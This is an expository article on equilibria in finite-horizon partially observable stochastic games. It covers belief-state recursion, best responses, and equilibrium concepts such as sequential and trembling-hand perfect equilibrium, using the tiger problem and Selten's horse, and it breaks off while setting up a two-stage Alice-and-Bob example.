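# Equilibria of finite-horizon partially observable stochastic games, and why backward recursion fails for them

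## The model, and why a single player can work backwards

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) models several decision-makers who act over a number of stages in a world whose state they may not see. At each stage, all players choose an action simultaneously. The actions change the hidden state, and every player then receives a reward and a private, possibly unreliable signal. Examples include poker and two robots searching a building without a radio link. The POSG combines the earlier stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and in which several players all see the state, with the earlier partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single player does not see it.

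Backward recursion, which Richard Bellman made standard, works for both of the older models. It starts with the last stage, finds the best choice in every situation that could arise there, and uses the resulting values to solve the stage before. This generally fails for a POSG, and much of the research on these games is about finding something else to recurse on.

### The game and its stages

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define the game by seven ingredients:

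- a finite set of players $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$;
- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a probability distribution $b_0$ over $S$, from which chance draws the first state;
- for each player $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions;
- for each player $i$, a finite set $O_i$ of observations;
- the probabilities $P(s', o \mid s, a)$ that the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and to the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$;
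- for each player $i$, a reward function $R_i(s, a)$.

A stage begins in some state $s$. Each player picks an action without seeing what the others pick, and player $i$ earns $R_i(s, a)$. Chance then draws the next state and the observations jointly from $P$, and player $i$ sees only $o_i$. The game stops after a fixed number of stages $T$, called the horizon, and each player tries to maximize their expected total reward.

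A player learns the reward only if the observation reveals it. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside. The players' observations also need not be independent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) deliberately leaves the joint observation probabilities unfactored because sensor noise is often correlated.

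### Histories and strategies

Player $i$'s private history is the list of that player's actions and observations so far, $h_i = (a_i^1, o_i^1, a_i^2, o_i^2, \dots)$. The player can base decisions only on this history, so a strategy is a rule that gives action probabilities for every private history. A pure strategy, which uses no randomness, can be drawn as a policy tree, with the first action at the root, a branch for each observation, and the next action at the end of each branch, down to the last stage.

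The number of policy trees grows quickly with the number of stages. A tree with $T$ stages has $1 + |O_i| + \dots + |O_i|^{T-1}$ nodes, and each node can have any of the $|A_i|$ actions. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees for two stages, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five.

A player can randomise with a mixed strategy, which draws one whole policy tree before play begins and then follows it, or with a behavioural strategy, which draws an action afresh at each private history. By Kuhn's theorem (1953), the two are interchangeable under perfect recall, the condition that players never forget what they did or what they knew. For any strategy of one kind, there is then a strategy of the other kind that produces the same probabilities over outcomes whatever the other players do. The behavioural strategy equivalent to a given mixed strategy plays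 action $a$ at history $h$ with a conditional probability, which is the total weight of the trees that are consistent with $h$ and choose $a$ there, divided by the total weight of the trees consistent with $h$.

Suppose a player tosses a coin to choose between "left, then left" and "right, then right". The equivalent behavioural strategy tosses a coin at the first stage and repeats the first action at the second. A player who had forgotten the first action could not do this, since two separate tosses can give different actions. In a POSG the private history contains the player's own past actions, so perfect recall holds. With four stages, two actions and two observations, a mixed strategy is a distribution over 32,768 trees, while a behavioural strategy needs only one probability at each of 85 histories.

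### Special cases, and the game tree

A POSG with one player is a POMDP. If every player observes the new state, it is Shapley's stochastic game. Players can then all condition on the same state, and Bernstein and colleagues note that the exact recursive algorithms closely resemble those for one player who sees the state. If all players have the same reward function, the POSG is a decentralised POMDP, the standard model of a team that cannot pool its information. Stochastic games and decentralised POMDPs overlap, but neither class contains the other.

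Every POSG with a finite horizon can also be converted into an extensive-form game, the tree that game theorists use for poker and similar games, by a construction that Kovařík and colleagues give. Players who move simultaneously in the POSG move one after another in the tree, without seeing the choices made earlier in the same stage. A chance node then draws the next state and the observations. A player's information set, a group of nodes that the player cannot tell apart, consists of exactly the nodes at which that player has the same private history.

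The proof uses a slight variant of the POSG that marks which observations are public; erasing the marks leaves an ordinary POSG with the same strategic content. The tree always has perfect recall. Conversely, any tree with perfect recall comes from such a game provided it is "timeable", meaning that every node can be given a clock time so that nodes in the same information set share a time. The two models are therefore strategically equivalent under these conditions, but the classical tree records what a player knows only when that player is about to move, which is not enough in general to work out which facts are common knowledge. Methods that recurse on common knowledge therefore have to get it from the original game.

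### One player: recursion on beliefs

Take a single player and drop the subscripts. If the player could see the state, Bellman's method would need one value per state and stage. With the state hidden, the player could in principle keep the whole history, but histories pile up. The remedy is to replace the history with a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

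$$b^{a,o}(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\, P(s', o \mid s, a)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, which gives the probability of seeing $o$. Once the player has the belief, nothing else in the history helps predict the state or future rewards. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that remembering only the most likely state is not enough, because a player who is unsure may do best to use a stage to gather information.

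The belief now takes the place of the state. Write $V_t(b)$ for the largest expected reward with $t$ stages to go, and set $V_0 = 0$. Then

$$V_{t+1}(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V_t(b^{a,o}) \Big\}.$$

Beliefs form a continuum, so a table cannot list the value of every belief. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that the value function still has a finite description. A policy tree $p$ has an expected reward $v_p(s)$ from each starting state $s$. Its expected reward from a belief $b$ is the average $\sum_s b(s) v_p(s)$, which is linear in $b$. There are finitely many trees, so $V_t$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions and is therefore piecewise linear and convex.

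An algorithm can build the functions for $t+1$ stages from those for $t$. It attaches an old tree to each observation under each possible first action, computes the new values, and uses a linear program to discard every tree that is not needed at any belief, which is usually most of them.

### Two doors and a tiger

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates this with two states. A tiger is behind one of two doors, left or right, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door gives 10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the correct side with probability 0.85. After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random side. Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left.

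With one stage to go, opening the right door is worth $110b - 100$, opening the left door is worth $10 - 110b$, and listening is worth $-1$. $V_1$ is the upper surface of these three lines. Opening right is best when $b$ is above 0.9, opening left when $b$ is below 0.1, and listening in between.

With two stages to go there are 27 policy trees, and five are enough. Each of them starts by listening:

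| After listening | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best when $b$ is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left whatever the sound | −101 | 9 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Open left if the sound came from the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen again | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Open right if the sound came from the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
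| Open right whatever the sound | 9 | −101 | 0.98 to 1 |

With three stages and $b = 0.5$, listening moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15, which are worth the same by symmetry. At 0.85 the fourth row applies, so $V_2(0.85) = 0.85 \times 7.35 - 0.15 \times 16.85 = 3.72$. Hence $V_3(0.5) = -1 + 3.72 = 2.72$. The player gets this value by listening twice, then opening a door if the two sounds agree and listening again if they do not. Two sounds from the left take the belief to 0.97, past the 0.9 threshold. With only two stages, the player hears just one sound before the last action, so the belief does not reach the threshold and $V_2(0.5) = -2$.

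### What makes the recursion valid

The recursion first requires a belief that does not depend on the strategy that led to it. Bayes' formula above contains the action taken, the observation received and the probabilities $P$, but not the player's strategy. The probability of a sequence of states together with a history is a product of chance's probabilities and the player's own action probabilities. Those action probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same for every sequence of states consistent with that history, and they cancel in the division. A player who listened according to plan and one who listened because a coin came up heads therefore hold the same belief after the same sound.

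The other requirement is that the value of a belief be a single number. Several plans may be optimal from the same belief, but they are all worth $V_t(b)$, so the calculation for the stage before is the same whichever one the player follows. In the top and bottom rows of the tiger problem's table, for example, opening the door at once and then listening earns exactly as much as listening first and then opening, so $V_3$ is the same either way. The player also never needs to randomise, because an average over several plans cannot be worth more than the best of them.

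With more than one player, both of these can fail.

### A best response is a one-player problem

Some of the recursion survives in a game if the other players' strategies are held fixed. Player $i$ then faces a POMDP, though not one over $S$. The others act on their private histories, so to predict their actions player $i$ needs beliefs about those histories as well. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, accordingly take as the hidden state the pair $(s, h_{-i})$, the state of the world together with the histories of everyone else. If the others play $\pi_{-i}$, the probabilities of this larger problem are

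$$\Pr(s', h'_{-i}, o_i \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\, P(s', o_i, o_{-i} \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $h'_{-i}$ is $h_{-i}$ with the new actions and observations added. Bayes' rule and the recursion then apply as before.

In the two-player tiger problem, the players share one reward. They get 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. If one listens while the other opens a door, they get 9 if the door is safe and −101 if it is the tiger's. If both listen, they get −2. Suppose player 2 will listen and then open the door opposite the sound. Player 1 also listens, and hears the tiger on the left. Player 1 then gives probability 0.7225 to "tiger left, and player 2 heard left", 0.1275 to "tiger left, and player 2 heard right", 0.0225 to "tiger right, and player 2 heard left" and 0.1275 to "tiger right, and player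 2 heard right". With one stage left, opening the right door is worth −12.2 and listening −7.5, so player 1 should listen. If player 2 planned to open the right door regardless of the sound, opening it too would be worth 9.5 and listening still −7.5, so player 1 should open it. Player 1's best action therefore depends on player 2's plan, even though player 1 gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left in both cases.

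Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, applied the same reduction to a poker game with eight cards and one possible bet per player. They first computed a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone; it gives the dealer 0.0625 coins per game. They then fixed the dealer's equilibrium strategy and solved the gambler's POMDP by recursion. The resulting strategy earns the gambler −0.0625, the most anyone can get against that dealer, and it always bets or never bets with exactly the same cards as the equilibrium strategy. With the other cards, betting and not betting have equal value, so the recursion does not determine how often to bet. They chose to bet half the time with those cards, which does no harm against this dealer, but a different opponent might exploit it.

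The pair $(s, h_{-i})$ can take more values at each stage because the other players' histories get longer. This growth stops if the other players use finite-state controllers, which are strategies with a fixed number of memory states, and the reduction then extends to games without a last stage (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021).

The probabilities in player $i$'s POMDP depend on $\pi_{-i}$. If player 2 changes their plan for the first stage, player 1's belief after the same history changes, and every value computed from that belief must be recomputed. Player 1 can therefore work backwards only once player 2's whole strategy is fixed, and player 2 likewise needs player 1's whole strategy to be fixed first.

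## What counts as a solution: equilibrium concepts when histories are private

Each player's planning problem depends on the other players' strategies, so a solution of a POSG has to specify all the strategies jointly. Most of the definitions of a solution in game theory have the same requirements for how players act in situations that the strategies lead to. They differ mainly in their requirements for situations that the strategies never lead to, which matter here because backward recursion has to assign values to those situations as well.

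### Nash equilibrium

Write $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ for a strategy profile, which contains one strategy for each player, and $J_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected total reward. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \pi'_i.$$

Every finite-horizon POSG has at least one Nash equilibrium. Each player has finitely many policy trees, so the game amounts to a single simultaneous choice of trees, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Each player's mixed strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Expected reward is linear in the player's own mixed strategy, so the best responses to any given strategies of the others form a non-empty convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point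 theorem then gives a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others, and Kuhn's theorem converts the mixed strategies into behavioural ones.

The players may need to randomise, which a single player never needs to do. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails, and player 1 wins a coin if the picks match while player 2 wins it if they differ. Whatever the two picks are, one player would have done better by switching. In the only equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability.

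A game can also have several equilibria with different values. In a single stage of the two-player tiger problem, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, both players listening is an equilibrium with value −2. Both opening the left door is also an equilibrium, with value −15, because a player who deviated would lower the shared reward to −46 by listening or to −100 by opening the right door. By symmetry, both opening the right door is an equilibrium too. If the players compute their equilibria separately, player 1 may open the left door while player 2 opens the right door, and they then get −100, which is worse than in any equilibrium.

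### The value of a zero-sum game

This difficulty disappears in zero-sum games. Let $u(x, y)$ be player 1's expected total reward when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$; player 2 gets $-u(x, y)$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v.$$

Player 1 can guarantee at least $v$, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $v$. The number $v$ is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy secures it.

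Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria. Since player 2 cannot gain by leaving $y$, and player 1 cannot gain by leaving $x'$, we have $u(x, y) \le u(x, y') \le u(x', y')$. The same argument with the roles swapped gives $u(x', y') \le u(x', y) \le u(x, y)$, so all four numbers are equal. The strategies are interchangeable, so a player can compute an equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has found. We can also evaluate a strategy $x$ on its own by its exploitability, $v - \min_y u(x, y)$, which is how far its payoff falls below the value $v$ against a best-responding opponent.

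### Histories that play never reaches

A Nash strategy must continue optimally from any private history that play reaches with positive probability, since otherwise the player could gain by changing it there. At other histories it may prescribe almost anything. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with a card game in which player 1 may either quit or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 quits in every equilibrium, so player 2 never has to guess, and planning to guess "ace" is an equilibrium strategy with zero exploitability. But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "ace" earns player 2 about $19 on average, compared with about $981 for guessing "not the ace".

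Some POSGs do not have this problem. A player who has deviated from their own strategy can still form a belief, because their own action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule fails only when a player observes something that the other players' strategies rule out. This cannot happen in the two-player tiger problem, because either player may hear either sound whatever they both do. In any game where every joint observation always has positive probability, we can start from a Nash equilibrium and replace each player's choices after their own deviations with optimal ones. Players who follow their strategies never reach those histories, so the outcome stays the same and the new strategies are optimal everywhere. The definitions below matter when a player can observe another player doing something that player's strategy rules out, such as making an unexpected bet in poker.

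### Subgame perfection

Reinhard Selten's first remedy, from 1965, was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a single node and contains either all or none of the nodes in each information set. A profile is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. When everyone sees everything, each node starts a subgame, and finding a subgame perfect equilibrium amounts to solving the tree backwards.

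Subgame perfection usually adds nothing to Nash equilibrium in a POSG. Suppose both players in the tiger problem have listened and player 1 has heard the tiger on the left. Player 1's information set contains nodes with the tiger on the left and nodes with the tiger on the right. A subgame that contains one of these nodes must contain all of them, and their only common ancestor is the start of the game, where chance places the tiger. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. If the players see the state and one another's actions, a new subgame begins at every stage, but private histories normally prevent this.

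### Selten's horse

Selten later showed with a three-player example how much gets through. The example is known as Selten's horse because of the shape of its tree. Player 1 chooses $C$ or $D$. After $C$, player 2 chooses $c$, which ends the game, or $d$. After $D$ or $d$, player 3 chooses $L$ or $R$ without knowing which of the two happened. It fits the POSG format with three stages and one real decision in each. Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, give the payoffs, noting that in their own experiment they accidentally paid player 2 three units instead of two after $D$ and $L$. The original payoffs are:

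| Play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$, $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$, $d$, $L$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $C$, $d$, $R$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $D$, $L$ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $D$, $R$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profile $(D, c, L)$ is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 1 by playing $C$. Player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 by playing $R$. Player 2 never moves and so cannot gain by changing plans. The profile is also subgame perfect, because the tree below player 2 contains only part of player 3's information set and so is not a subgame.

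Suppose, though, that player 1 does choose $C$. Player 2 expects player 3 to choose $L$, so $c$ is worth 1 to player 2 and $d$ is worth 4, and player 2 has no reason to carry out the plan to play $c$. The equilibrium depends on this plan, because if player 1 expected $d$, then $C$ would be worth 4 and $D$ only 3. The same problem arises if player 2 mixes. If player 2 plays $c$ with probability $p$, then $C$ is worth $p + 4(1 - p)$ to player 1, so $D$ is at least as good only if $p \ge 1/3$, but player 2 does best at that move with $p = 0$.

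In the remaining equilibria, players 1 and 2 choose $C$ and $c$, and player 3 plans to choose $L$ with a probability $q$ of at most 1/4. Players 1 and 2 each get 1. Player 1 would get $3q$ from $D$, and player 2 would get $4q$ from $d$, so neither gains by switching. Player 3 never moves in these equilibria, so whether the plan is reasonable depends on what player 3 would believe if asked to move. If player 3 would then assign probability $\alpha$ to player 1 having chosen $D$, $L$ is worth $2\alpha$ and $R$ is worth $1 - \alpha$, so $R$ is optimal when $\alpha \le 1/3$.

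People do not necessarily play this way. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, had fixed groups of three play the game repeatedly for two hours. The outcome $D$, $L$ made up 73% of plays and $C$, $c$ only 10%; when the groups changed every round, the figures were 41% and 16%. Sadanand and Tsakas argue that the objection to $(D, c, L)$ is excessive, since no equilibrium has player 2 choosing $d$ and so $c$ is not an empty threat. But player 1 still needs to expect $c$ with probability at least 1/3, even though choosing it would lower player 2's payoff by three units. The experiments are evidence about how people behave, and do not remove that inconsistency.

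### Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium

To judge choices at every history, one has to state what players believe there. An assessment is a pair $(\pi, \mu)$, where $\mu_i(s, h_{-i} \mid h_i)$ is the probability that player $i$, having seen $h_i$, gives to state $s$ and the other players' histories $h_{-i}$. It is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality:** at every private history, the rest of the player's strategy maximises their expected remaining reward, given their beliefs and the others' strategies.
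- **Bayes' rule on the path of play:** at every history that has positive probability under $\pi$, the beliefs come from $\pi$ by Bayes' rule.

Graham (2011), in *Assessment Equilibria*, describes this as the weakest consistency requirement usually discussed. It rules out $(D, c, L)$ in Selten's horse, because player 2 knows exactly where they are and $c$ is not optimal there. It allows $(C, c, R)$, since player 3 can hold any belief with $\alpha \le 1/3$.

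That freedom can go too far. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, construct a game in which Bob privately knows his type, which is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and Alice privately knows the result of a coin toss that affects nothing. Bob publicly chooses −1 or +1; choosing −1 raises his payoff by 0.2 and lowers Alice's by 1. Then each picks −1, 0 or +1 at the same time. Alice earns 1 if she picks either 0 or Bob's type, and Bob loses 1 if their picks are the same.

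In one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, Bob always chooses +1 at the start. Alice then picks 0 and Bob picks something else, so he gets 0 and she gets 1. If Bob chooses −1 instead, Alice becomes certain that his type is +1 if her coin shows heads and −1 if it shows tails. She then picks the type she believes in with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Bob cannot see the coin, so to him each of her three possible picks has probability 1/3. Choosing −1 would therefore give him $0.2 - 1/3$, which is less than the 0 he gets from choosing +1.

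Alice's beliefs are absurd, because the coin carries no information about Bob. Suppose she had to give the same probability $p$ to type +1 whatever the coin shows. Picking 0 would then be worth 1 to her, +1 would be worth $p$ and −1 would be worth $1 - p$. At least one of +1 and −1 would be worth less than 1, so she would never pick it. Bob could pick that number safely and keep the 0.2, so he would always choose −1 at the start, and Alice would get 0. The irrelevant coin changes the outcome only because weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium puts no restriction on beliefs after surprises.

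Other versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium restrict these beliefs in various ways, and the game theorist Milchtaich calls the general notion "somewhat nebulous". Tang and colleagues note that their argument also applies to one of the stricter versions, proposed by Joel Watson.

### Sequential equilibrium and trembling hands

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, kept sequential rationality but also required the assessment to be consistent. An assessment $(\pi, \mu)$ is consistent if some sequence of profiles $\pi^1, \pi^2, \dots$, each giving every action positive probability at every history, converges to $\pi$ and the corresponding beliefs converge to $\mu$. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs for each $\pi^n$ because no action has probability zero. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational.

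In Alice and Bob's game, Bob's small deviations cannot depend on a coin he does not see. Alice therefore has the same belief after heads as after tails under every $\pi^n$, and so also in the limit. In Selten's horse, suppose player 1 chooses $D$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and player 2 chooses $d$ with probability $k\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\alpha$ tends to $1/(1 + k)$, so any $k \ge 2$ gives a belief that supports $(C, c, R)$, which is therefore a sequential equilibrium.

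Taking limits is a technical device whose meaning is not always clear. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that a consistent belief need not correspond to any single conjecture about the strategies the opponents have been playing, contrary to a claim by Kreps and Wilson.

Selten's earlier solution, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), supposes that players sometimes choose actions by mistake. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the rules force every player to give every action at least probability $\varepsilon$ at every history, and the players play an equilibrium of this restricted game. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has one. Each restricted game has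 an equilibrium by the same kind of fixed-point argument as before, and since the strategies lie in a closed and bounded set, some sequence of these equilibria converges as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also sequential, so sequential equilibria always exist too, but a sequential equilibrium need not be perfect. Suppose two players each say "yes" or "no" once, and both earn 1 if both say "yes" and 0 otherwise. Both saying "no" is a sequential equilibrium, because neither can gain by deviating alone and there are no later histories to consider. It is not perfect, because saying "yes" is strictly better if the other player might say "yes" by accident. Sequential equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal only in the limit as mistakes vanish, while trembling-hand perfection requires them to be optimal against the small mistakes themselves. Pimienta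 and Shen show in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, meaning for all payoffs outside a negligible set of ties.

### A Bellman condition at every history

Tang and colleagues prove that sequential equilibrium has an equivalent definition that drops beliefs in favour of values. It assigns a number $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ to every private history and every action there. The profile $\pi$ is a sequential equilibrium if there are such numbers with two properties:

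- at every history $h_i$, player $i$ gives positive probability only to actions with the largest $Q_i(h_i, \cdot)$;
- there are profiles $\pi^n$ converging to $\pi$, in which every action always has positive probability, such that player $i$'s expected remaining reward under $\pi^n$ after $h_i$ and $a_i$ converges to $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$.

In Selten's horse, for example, the profile $(D, c, L)$ is not trembling-hand perfect. Player 2 plays $c$ with probability 1 and gets 1 from it. If player 3 chooses $R$ by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, player 2 would get $4(1 - \varepsilon)$ from $d$, which tends to 4 as $\varepsilon \to 0$.

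The limiting values satisfy

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = r_i(h_i, a_i) + \sum_{o_i} p_i(o_i \mid h_i, a_i)\, V_i(h_i, a_i, o_i), \qquad V_i(h_i) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

with $V_i = 0$ after the last stage. Here $r_i$ is the expected immediate reward and $p_i$ gives the probabilities of the next observation, both as limits under $\pi^n$. Since $\pi_i$ uses only the best actions, $V_i(h_i)$ equals $\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and the equations have the same form as Bellman's for one player. It is also enough to consider changes to one action at a time. If no single change helps at any history, no longer plan of deviations does.

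These equations check a proposed profile. Given the profile and the small mistakes around it, one forward pass through the game gives the probabilities of all joint histories, and one backward pass gives the values. The equations do not produce a profile, because $r_i$ and $p_i$, like the probabilities in the best-response POMDP, depend on the other players' strategies.

In Selten's horse, backward recursion would have to start with player 3, who moves last. Player 3's choice depends on $\alpha$, which depends on the choices of players 1 and 2, and those depend on what they expect player 3 to do. The POMDP has no such loop, since its beliefs do not depend on the player's strategy. For a game, the conditions at all the histories have to be solved together as one system. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, write the conditions as an algebraic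 system and solve it with cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a general method for such systems. As far as they know, theirs is the first program to find sequential equilibria symbolically for general finite games with imperfect information.

### Markov perfect, correlated and approximate equilibria

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players' choices depend only on the current state and stage, and after every history no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed the concept for games in which everyone sees the state and past actions, and every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium. The definition does not apply directly to a POSG because players do not observe a common state, although some methods replace the state with a shared belief.

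In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a whole profile of policy trees from a known distribution $\rho$ and privately tells each player their own tree. The players obey if, for every tree $p_i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $p'_i$,

$$\sum_{p_{-i}} \rho(p_i, p_{-i})\, \big[J_i(p_i, p_{-i}) - J_i(p'_i, p_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the players' trees independently. In the one-stage tiger problem, a mediator could toss a coin to choose a door and tell both players to open it, which avoids the −100 they risk when they randomise separately.

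An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, its payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. In other games, its payoff can be far from any equilibrium payoff. Suppose player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. The profile (up, left) gives both players 1, (up, right) gives both 0, (down, left) gives 1.01 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and (down, right) gives both 100. Down is always better for player 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is (down, right), but (up, left) is a 0.01-equilibrium. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium also allows large mistakes at unlikely histories. An error that lowers a player's payoff by 100 at a history reached with probability 0.0001 adds only 0.01 to the amount that player could gain by deviating.

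### Planning against a model of the others

All of these concepts describe strategy profiles in which no player gains by deviating alone. They are less helpful to someone designing one player without knowing the others, because there may be many equilibria and the others may not be playing any of them. Analyses of players uncertain about one another usually follow John Harsanyi in assuming a commonly known distribution over the kinds of players involved. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), this assumption is impractical for a designer whose agent will meet unknown agents.

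Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead define an interactive POMDP, in which each player has a model of the others and responds optimally to it. With two players, $i$ and $j$, the hidden state for player $i$ is a pair $(s, m_j)$ of the physical state and a model of player $j$. A model is either a fixed rule of behaviour or a description of $j$ as a planner with its own beliefs, abilities and preferences.

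The definition proceeds by levels. A level-0 planner has beliefs only about the physical state, so it solves an ordinary POMDP in which the other player's actions are part of the noise in the environment. A level-1 planner has beliefs about the state and level-0 models of the other player, a level-2 planner has beliefs about the state and level-1 models, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) connects this construction to the belief hierarchies that game theorists such as Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir studied earlier.

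After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, player $i$ updates the belief $b$ in three steps. Player $i$ solves each model $m_j$ to predict $j$'s action. For every observation $o_j$ that $j$ might then receive, player $i$ works out the model $m'_j$ that results when $j$ updates their own belief. Finally, player $i$ weights all the possibilities by Bayes' rule. With the probabilities $P$ of the POSG,

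$$b'(s', m'_j) \propto \sum_{s, m_j} b(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j) \sum_{o_j :\, m_j \to m'_j} P(s', o_i, o_j \mid s, a_i, a_j),$$

where the last sum runs over the observations that turn $m_j$ into $m'_j$. This is close to the best-response POMDP of Nair and colleagues, except that $j$'s behaviour comes from models one level down and not from a strategy that someone must supply. Level-0 planners need no model of anyone, so one can solve the levels from the bottom up, and Bellman's recursion works at each of them.

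The drawback is that the nesting has to stop at some level, because infinitely nested beliefs lead to behaviour that no computer can calculate. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore use a finite number of levels and accept that their planners are only boundedly optimal. A level-2 planner always assumes that the other player reasons less deeply, so when two level-2 planners meet, each is wrong about the other.

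The level at which the reasoning stops can also determine the answer. Neugebauer and colleagues worked out nested best responses in Selten's horse, starting with level-0 players who choose at random. From level 2 onwards, the responses repeat every five levels. Player 1 chooses $C$ at levels 2, 3 and 5, tosses a coin at level 4 and chooses $D$ at level 6, so the choice never settles as the level increases. In a zero-sum game, a best response to a wrong model of the opponent may also be highly exploitable. In the matching game, a player who is sure that the opponent will pick heads always picks the same side, and loses every time if the opponent always picks tails instead.

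An interactive POMDP therefore suits a designer who has good information about the other players. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a designer who lacks that information. The table shows how much each concept restricts what players do after a history that should not have occurred.

| Concept | Restriction on play after unexpected histories | Existence in finite games |
|---|---|---|
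| Nash equilibrium | None | Always |
| $\varepsilon$-equilibrium | None, and little at unlikely histories | Always |
| Correlated equilibrium | None | Always |
| Subgame perfect equilibrium | Only inside proper subgames, which a POSG usually lacks | Always |
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Optimal play, but under any beliefs | Always |
| Sequential equilibrium | Optimal play, under beliefs that are limits of those from slightly random play | Always |
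| Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | As for sequential equilibrium, and the strategies must also be limits of equilibria with small mistakes | Always |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | Optimal play after every history | When all players see the state and past actions |
| Interactive POMDP | Optimal play against the model; none after observations that the model rules out | An optimal strategy always exists for a given finite model |

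## Where backward recursion fails: a two-stage game worked through

The conditions for a sequential equilibrium are a way to check a proposed profile. Tang and colleagues describe a zero-sum game, small enough to solve by hand, in which trying to find a profile by working backwards from the last stage, as in a POMDP, goes wrong in several ways.

### The game and its solution

Chance draws a state $X_1$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. Alice picks a number $U_1$, also $+1$ or $-1$, and the state becomes $X_2 = X_1 U_1$. She can therefore make $X_2$ equal $+1$ by picking the same number as $X_1$, or $-1$ by picking the opposite number. Bob sees Alice's pick but neither state, and chooses up or down.

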